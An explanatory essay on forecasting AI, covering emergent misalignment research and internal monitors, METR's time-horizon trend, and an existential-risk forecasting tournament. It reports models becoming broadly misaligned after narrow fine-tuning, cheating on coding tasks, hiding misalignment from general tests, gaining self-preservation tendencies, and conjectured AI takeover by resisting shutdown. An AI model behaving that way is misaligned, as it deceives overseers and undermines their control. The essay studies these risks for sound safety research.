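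Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can learn to misbehave in one field alone, but they had to add a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. Without the penalty, training produced general misalignment, which had a lower loss and held up better when the weights were disturbed. Evans suggests an intuitive reason. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, which includes many villains but hardly anyone who is kind and honest except when writing Python. Training can therefore turn the assistant into a familiar kind of villain more easily than into someone who misbehaves only in code.

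Evans stresses that this is not a full explanation, and there are others. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that the harmful training also damages the model's general ability to keep different characters apart.

The GPT-4 forecasts relied on tests of smaller models, but such tests would have been falsely reassuring here. GPT-4o mini, a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, showed no misalignment unless the prompt asked for code, and the older and smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less than GPT-4o. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported a stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1. Weaker models may not recognize what makes the code harmful, in which case misalignment would increase as models get better at recognizing it. Other datasets do produce misalignment in small models, so a developer could have detected the problem in them, but only with the right dataset.

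Testing during training is more promising. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved copies of several models every five training steps as the models learned to write insecure code. On average, 93% of the learning came before any misalignment appeared, so a developer could stop early and keep most of the skill. The developer would need to know which misbehaviour to look for at each step.

### The "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o

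In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most.

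The search had three steps:

1. Put the same 44 questions to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and rank the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose.
2. Take the top 1,000 and "steer" with each one, adding its direction to the original model's activity to see whether misalignment appears, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity to see whether misalignment fades.
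3. Read the texts that most strongly activate the features that pass.

Of the ten features that remained, the strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Several others were related to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The increase in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model in that comparison from every aligned one. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on bad advice strengthens the model's existing representations of villainous characters, because those representations make such advice more probable. The change was easy to reverse, as 35 steps of training on secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%.

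This is good causal evidence, because the researchers altered the features and saw the behaviour change. But they were explaining a result Betley's team had already found. They chose questions to bring out misalignment and kept the features that produced it. They partly addressed this by repeating the first step with only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, so an analyst who didn't know about the problem might have noticed them. It is much less certain that the analyst would have recognised which of the 100 features mattered.

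### Internal measurements as forecasts

Wang and colleagues also found warning signs that their behavioural test missed. They trained separate models on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active with as little as 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. The main test showed no misalignment in that model, but other tests found more deception.

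The team compared finished models instead of following one model over time, so the 5% result does not establish that raised activity is an early warning. On the main test, the models with 5% bad data never misbehaved, and their raised activity could be a false alarm. *Emergent misalignment evident in activations* provides some evidence against that. It describes a similar pattern in two small Llama models. A search for better test questions, such as ones with a fixed choice of answers, revealed misaligned behaviour at lower doses of bad data than ordinary questions did. The raised activity may therefore have reflected misaligned behaviour that the original tests were not sensitive enough to detect.

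Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to a true forecast with "persona vectors", directions in a model's activity that correspond to a trait such as evil. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises their proposal as measuring how strongly the training data point along such a vector and flagging suspicious datasets before fine-tuning starts. *Concept Influence* (2026) credits them with showing that the vectors can identify data that will cause a trait. A developer could have run this check on the insecure code, but only after deciding to check a coding dataset for "evil".

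In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that tracks seven directions inside a model during training, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and counted a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On datasets not used for calibration, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the others. But it rarely gave advance warning. In 24 runs that turned dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold in only four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and late in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor mainly as a way to decide when to run full tests, since it takes little compute. It also transfers unevenly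 to other models. On a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16.4% afterwards.

Before fine-tuning a single model with 14 billion parameters, Nadaf had it read identical answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The difference in the model's activity gave a set of "persona" directions. Blocking these throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But with the persona directions blocked, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data.

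Nadaf then calculated how far the first training step would shift probability towards misaligned answers on each question. The result correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the shifts that followed, up to 375 steps later, mostly because it predicted which questions' answers move easily under any training. Although the calculation predicted this other internal measure well, it was wrong about behaviour. The first step pointed further towards misalignment for insecure code than for the same code with an educational purpose, but 1.8% to 5.2% of the models' written answers were misaligned after insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version.

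In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the activity a question produced in a model before fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in how aligned the answers were afterwards. Zhang and colleagues needed the fine-tuned models' scores on some of the questions to fit that relationship. Their method could therefore help testers choose further questions, but it could not replace the first round of tests.

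Forecasts based on a model's internals work better for simpler kinds of learning. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught models arbitrary labels that followed a hidden rule, such as one animal for all the cities on a given continent. They then tested whether the models gave the right animal for cities left out of training. Models did better when a linear readout could more easily recover the original fact, here the continent, from their activity before fine-tuning. Across 70 such relations, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 within each of eleven models. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) predicts which passages a model will memorise from the model's initial loss on them, the effect of a single training step, and results from one earlier run. In both studies the researchers chose the outcome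 in advance and could score it exactly, whereas in emergent misalignment the outcome itself was unexpected.

### Predicting side effects without looking inside

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested how well researchers can now predict the side effects of fine-tuning. They trained three models towards each of 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking, and measured how the other 23 changed. They scored each prediction method by rank correlation, where 1 means it put the side effects in exactly the right order and 0 means it did no better than chance.

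| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with actual side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model, in its instructions, to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training the model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Known correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| Each model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |

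Running the experiment on another model gave the best predictions, and this requires no knowledge of how the models work inside. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of 2026, did only half as well when given a description of the experiment without the results. Some side effects would be hard to guess. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training a model to claim sentience strengthened its tendency to preserve itself. These correlations come from one training run per trait and a single main judge, so small differences between them mean little.

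AI may get better at forecasting. *Training model to predict its own generalization* reports that models can learn to answer questions about how a given set of training examples would change them, and that they then predict emergent misalignment better than models without this training. The method had not yet been tested on cases that are truly hard to predict.

### What interpretability can support at the end of 2026

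Optimists can argue that these are early results from a young field. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues that unintended behaviour is so hard to predict because we don't understand models' internals, and he looks to interpretability for the remedy. The work on emergent misalignment gives this hope some support. Within months of the discovery, researchers had found internal directions that control the behaviour, and Soligo and colleagues showed that models fine-tuned on different data converge on the same direction. Wang and colleagues wrote that sparse autoencoders had helped them make progress faster than simpler methods would have, and they proposed building an early-warning system on the features that sparse autoencoders find.

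Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, by contrast, reported negative results with sparse autoencoders and turned to more pragmatic goals. Nghiem and colleagues also had poor results with them in their monitoring study, where the best version based on a sparse autoencoder missed 31.8% of dangerous copies. But their autoencoder had only 256 features, compared with 2.1 million in OpenAI's, so we can't infer much from this result about what a large one could do.

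DeepMind's doubts do not rule out progress, but they fit the evidence on forecasting better than Amodei's hopes do.

At the end of 2026, developers can use interpretability to test a proposed cause of a known behaviour, screen data for a named trait, and monitor training runs that resemble the ones used for calibration. The results can give them reasons to investigate a model, but the lack of a warning is poor evidence that the model is safe. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work in which diluting the bad data, or adding harmless training afterwards, hid misalignment from general tests, but the misalignment remained on prompts that resembled the original training. Nghiem and colleagues had not tested their monitor against deliberately hidden behaviour of this kind, and it failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began.

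For a forecaster, the most important gap is in choosing what to predict, because persona vectors, trait monitors and first-step calculations all start with a behaviour that someone already has in mind. In these studies, researchers never used an internal measurement to identify a harmful behaviour that nobody was looking for and then saw it appear.

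## Extrapolating a trend: the length of task an AI agent can complete

A forecaster can also extend the past growth of one measure of ability, without considering the training process or the model's internals. The best-known such measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI agent completes with a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, introduced it in March 2025. People on all sides of the debate about how soon AI could do a software engineer's job now cite METR's chart of time horizons.

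### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four file names is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes about an hour. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, takes eight hours. A computer can score every task.

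The team then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Next, each AI agent tried each task about eight times, and the researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent they fitted an S-shaped curve:

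probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, σ is a function that runs from 0 to 1, and h and β are constants to fit. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the probability is 0.8. For example, if h is 100 minutes and β is 0.86 (with natural logarithms), the 80% horizon is 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

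Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. The points lay close to a straight line, which means the horizon grew exponentially. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

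METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean it has a 50% chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

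### Measurements up to November 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes its move in January 2026 to a larger set of 228 tasks. The best model METR measured on them, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 3 hours to just over 12. A few weeks later, METR put the next version, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures to show where the upper part of the curve lay. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR saying the measurement was "extremely noisy". By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

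On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes, relaying a report by The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

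### How much the doubling time matters

To extrapolate, a forecaster needs only a starting horizon h₀ and a doubling time d. After m months, the horizon is

h₀ × 2^(m/d)

From 2.5 hours, two years of doubling every seven months gives about 27 hours, or most of a working week. Doubling every four months gives 160 hours, close to a working month. The two forecasts differ sixfold, although both doubling times are reasonable readings of METR's data. Which one a forecaster gets depends largely on how far back the fitted line goes:

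| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth over two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| Released since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| Released since 2024 | 89 days | 295-fold |

Even with the starting year fixed at 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to between 23-fold and 113-fold growth over two years. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With its old task set, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

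Over long periods, an error in the starting horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the true starting horizon is half the measured one, the forecast is off by one doubling time, which is four to seven months. If the doubling time is wrong, the forecast's error grows with every year it covers.

### How the trend has fared

The seven-month trend has turned out too slow. In March 2025 the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months from there would have led to about 7 hours by November 2026, and doubling every four months to 32 hours. The reported figure, about a working week, is nearer 40 hours. (The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.)

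Kwa and colleagues partly allowed for this by noting that progress might have sped up in 2024. They projected that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That is about two doublings from 40 hours, which would take seven months at the current pace or 14 months at the slower long-run pace. At either pace, agents would get there before mid-2028.

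Forecasters who adjusted for the faster pace still guessed too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted how long the best horizon would be at the end of the year. She recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Her median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought the forecast was much too conservative. The November figure is at about her 80th percentile.

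Some faster forecasts also failed. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that larger-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, could bring the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of little more than two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. The trend therefore predicted 2025 better than that argument did, but it predicted 2026 poorly. One series with a handful of leading models a year is too little data to determine how far to trust the trend next time.

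### Tidy tasks and real work

Critics object most often that METR's tasks are too tidy, because they are self-contained and come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues tested whether this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR has also found exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differ greatly between fields.

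A task's length also depends on who does it. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it, and the agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. So a "two-hour" task might take someone who knows the project between 7 and 24 minutes. METR advises readers to think of task length as the time a new hire or a freelancer would need. It also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

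The November update included work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

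OpenAI reported in November that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. This suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on OpenAI's own research, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that OpenAI's agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

The difference is larger still at 80% success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than those OpenAI finds in its internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons, so Naam inferred them from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Some real requests may also be impossible to fulfil, and if more than a fifth are, no agent can reach 80%. These problems make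 the exact multiples doubtful, but they hardly explain a gap of this size. Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026, which is more worrying for anyone extrapolating. If that continues, METR's finding of similar growth on tidy and messy tasks will not hold for real work.

### Few long tasks

METR has little data at the task lengths that now matter most. Its January set had 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and only five of those had times measured from people doing them. In a review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) notes that none took more than 30 hours and estimates that the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction.

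*How to game the METR plot*, a critical commentary, shows how a few tasks can move an estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The commentary argues against drawing large conclusions about AI's future from 14 tasks.

Kwa and colleagues answer that such errors affect all models alike. If the long tasks in the set happen to be easy, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the slope of the line hardly changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty about the human times, supports them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons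 themselves by a factor of 2.3. The check could not rule out that METR had used more capable people for harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time.

A doubling in task length may not represent the same amount of progress at every length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI agents, and that difficulty climbs again after that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth was over this easier range, which is a reason for caution about extending the trend. However, agents have since passed through the harder range without slowing down.

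### Success rates too low for unsupervised work

Few employers would leave an agent alone with a job it gets wrong half the time, or even one time in five. METR replies that it cannot measure a 99% horizon accurately, because this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

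That reply concerns how fast the horizons grow, but an employer also needs to know how long they are. Extending METR's curve gives a rough guess. If an agent's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, its 99% horizon is about 12 minutes. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests a different curve, on which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each additional minute of task length. This gives a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. Ord's model is at best an approximation, since it also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% one, whereas Kwa and colleagues measured a quarter to a sixth. Nobody has tested either curve at 99%, but on both of them the same agent can do a week's work at even odds and well under an hour's work at the reliability that many jobs require.

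### No theory of why the trend holds

METR uses an exponential because it fit the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing, and a forecaster who has seen only the rising part of such a curve cannot tell where it will flatten. This is a sound reason not to predict a particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

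Without a theory, forecasters can only guess why the trend continues. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that other tasks may not have sped up as much. If these changes caused the speedup, METR's tasks are the kind that has improved fastest. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* raised the possibility that the fast pace was temporary and would slow significantly in 2026 or 2027, but it had not done so by November 2026.

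### Extrapolating from inputs

The main alternative is to forecast what goes into a model and infer its abilities from that. The two most important inputs are training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much developers get out of each unit of compute. Their product is called effective compute. If compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold.

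The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, from May 2024, made a projection of this kind that is now due. It estimated that, if trends continued, some models would by the end of 2026 use 40 to 100 times as much training compute as the largest models of 2023, and training methods would use it 3 to 20 times more efficiently. Multiplying these figures gives 120 to 2,000 times as much effective compute. The first full edition, in January 2025, kept the estimate of about 100-fold growth in training compute by the end of 2026 and added an estimate of 10,000-fold growth by 2030.

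According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That record doesn't measure the compute spent on training one model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has access to the real figures for its Claude models, and he writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵, so those models used at most about five times as much, far below the 40-fold increase projected in the Safety Report. That projection was about the largest models, and another company may have trained one on that scale. Even so, a forecaster who relied on compute alone would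 have been wrong about what leading models needed.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in abilities to better algorithms, which are much harder to observe than data centres. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain in efficiency from test scores and computing power. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so they built a statistical model that puts the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models on one scale. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test and see how much less compute a later model needed to reach a given score. They estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate it would improve about 36-fold in two years, which is more than the top of the Safety Report's range for nearly three years.

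Estimates like this depend on outsiders' figures for compute. If outsiders overstate every model's compute by the same factor, the growth rate is unaffected. If they overstate it more for newer models, they will attribute some of the progress from better methods to extra chips.

Even with perfect figures for both inputs, forecasters would still have to predict abilities from effective compute. Developers can forecast a model's loss, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and Kaplan recommends using loss to predict how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss doesn't account for the later reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what they need for METR's tasks.

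AI now also affects the inputs to its own progress. METR examined Anthropic's internal records and found that abilities there had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies if AI's help with research is the cause. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, to double the overall growth rate. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up algorithmic progress two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much effective labour, and more as easy discoveries run out. Any straight line on METR's chart will be too low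 if AI's contribution keeps growing, because the doubling time will keep shrinking, and too high if new ideas become harder to find faster than AI speeds up the search.

Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between these. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The METR and Anthropic researchers who saw that evidence were quite unsure how to interpret it.

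## Putting numbers on catastrophe: the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

METR can extend its trend because it has years of measurements to fit. No comparable series exists for catastrophes caused by AI, so estimates of their probability have to rely on people's judgement. The most thorough attempt to collect such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and the tournament covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI.

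### Four stages of forecasting and argument

The tournament brought together 169 people. About half were superforecasters, meaning generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly in politics and economics. The rest were experts on the various risks, about 30 of them on AI. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, describes its four stages in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024):

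1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, then asked everyone to revise again.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and could make final changes.

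Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-range ones. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to the end of humanity. They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of all people within five years, and they counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

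The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a charitable movement with a strong interest in existential risk. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. These figures come from the full report, as quoted in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

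### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Ordinary forecasting tournaments pay people for accurate forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that this works poorly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Nobody could collect a reward for correctly forecasting human extinction, either. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of other experts and superforecasters, and the closest predictions scored highest.

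Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why this might encourage honest work. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. A lazy answer is zero, a quick internet search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. They could all win by saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will arrive at 500 million, they can win only by doing the modelling too.

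In an experiment, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different rewards. Those rewarded for predicting other people's forecasts were as accurate as those whose scores depended on real outcomes, and both did better than a group with no reward for accuracy. One known weakness of rewarding people for predicting others' forecasts is that they have a reason to ignore private information, since the others won't have used it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.

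The argument also holds only if different people who work carefully reach the same answer. That is plausible for pandemic deaths but much less so for extinction through AI, on which careful people disagree enormously. The tournament scored participants' predictions of others' forecasts separately from their own forecasts, so it gave them little direct reason to get their own right. As Scott Alexander writes in *The Extinction Tournament*, the exercise mostly relied on people with good records giving their honest impressions.

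### The estimates for AI

In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?* (2023), Hadshar and the institute report these median probabilities:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction through AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction through AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

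The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction is eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030, though both groups' estimates for 2030 are tiny. Opinions also varied widely within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' answers for 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

The experts were no gloomier than the superforecasters about extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. Both groups put the chance of it happening by 2100 at about 0.004%. Scientists have millions of years of evidence from which to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and with that evidence the two groups agreed.

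The two groups also broadly agreed that AI would keep improving. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The groups disagreed much more about how AI would affect the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

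A survey after the tournament supports the same conclusion. When Hadshar's team asked superforecasters to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The median among the AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. The gap between the groups shrank from about ninefold to sixfold, so different expectations about timing explain only a small part of it.

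The teams' written arguments help explain the disagreement that remained. Participants with low estimates stressed how hard it would be to kill almost everyone. They argued that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and that governments would fight back. They also expected regulators to keep AI away from critical systems. Participants with high estimates replied that people would hand over control because it was efficient, that a system might act first to prevent its own shutdown, and that it might need to succeed only once. They suggested it could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains. All of these arguments are conjecture, since nobody could point to a case where this had happened.

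When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters' risk estimates were low.

### Why months of argument changed so little

The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments, but the institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants were partly looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts only for the distant future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

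Participants who commented on the announcement also blamed the format. They had to argue in written comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. Better discussion might have brought the groups closer, and the organisers soon tested whether it would.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute describe an "adversarial collaboration" from April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31, reading, writing and talking on video calls. At the start, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians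 were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. The best crux for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

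A little arithmetic shows why even a good question does so little. If people are consistent, their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to their present one. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and knows of a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and the other would raise it to 29.7%:

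0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

So this person will usually end up slightly more worried than before. The sceptics expected to learn even less from METR's tests. According to Karger, they would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR had found the dangerous abilities, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of that.

The two sides disagreed much less about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave a 40% chance. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

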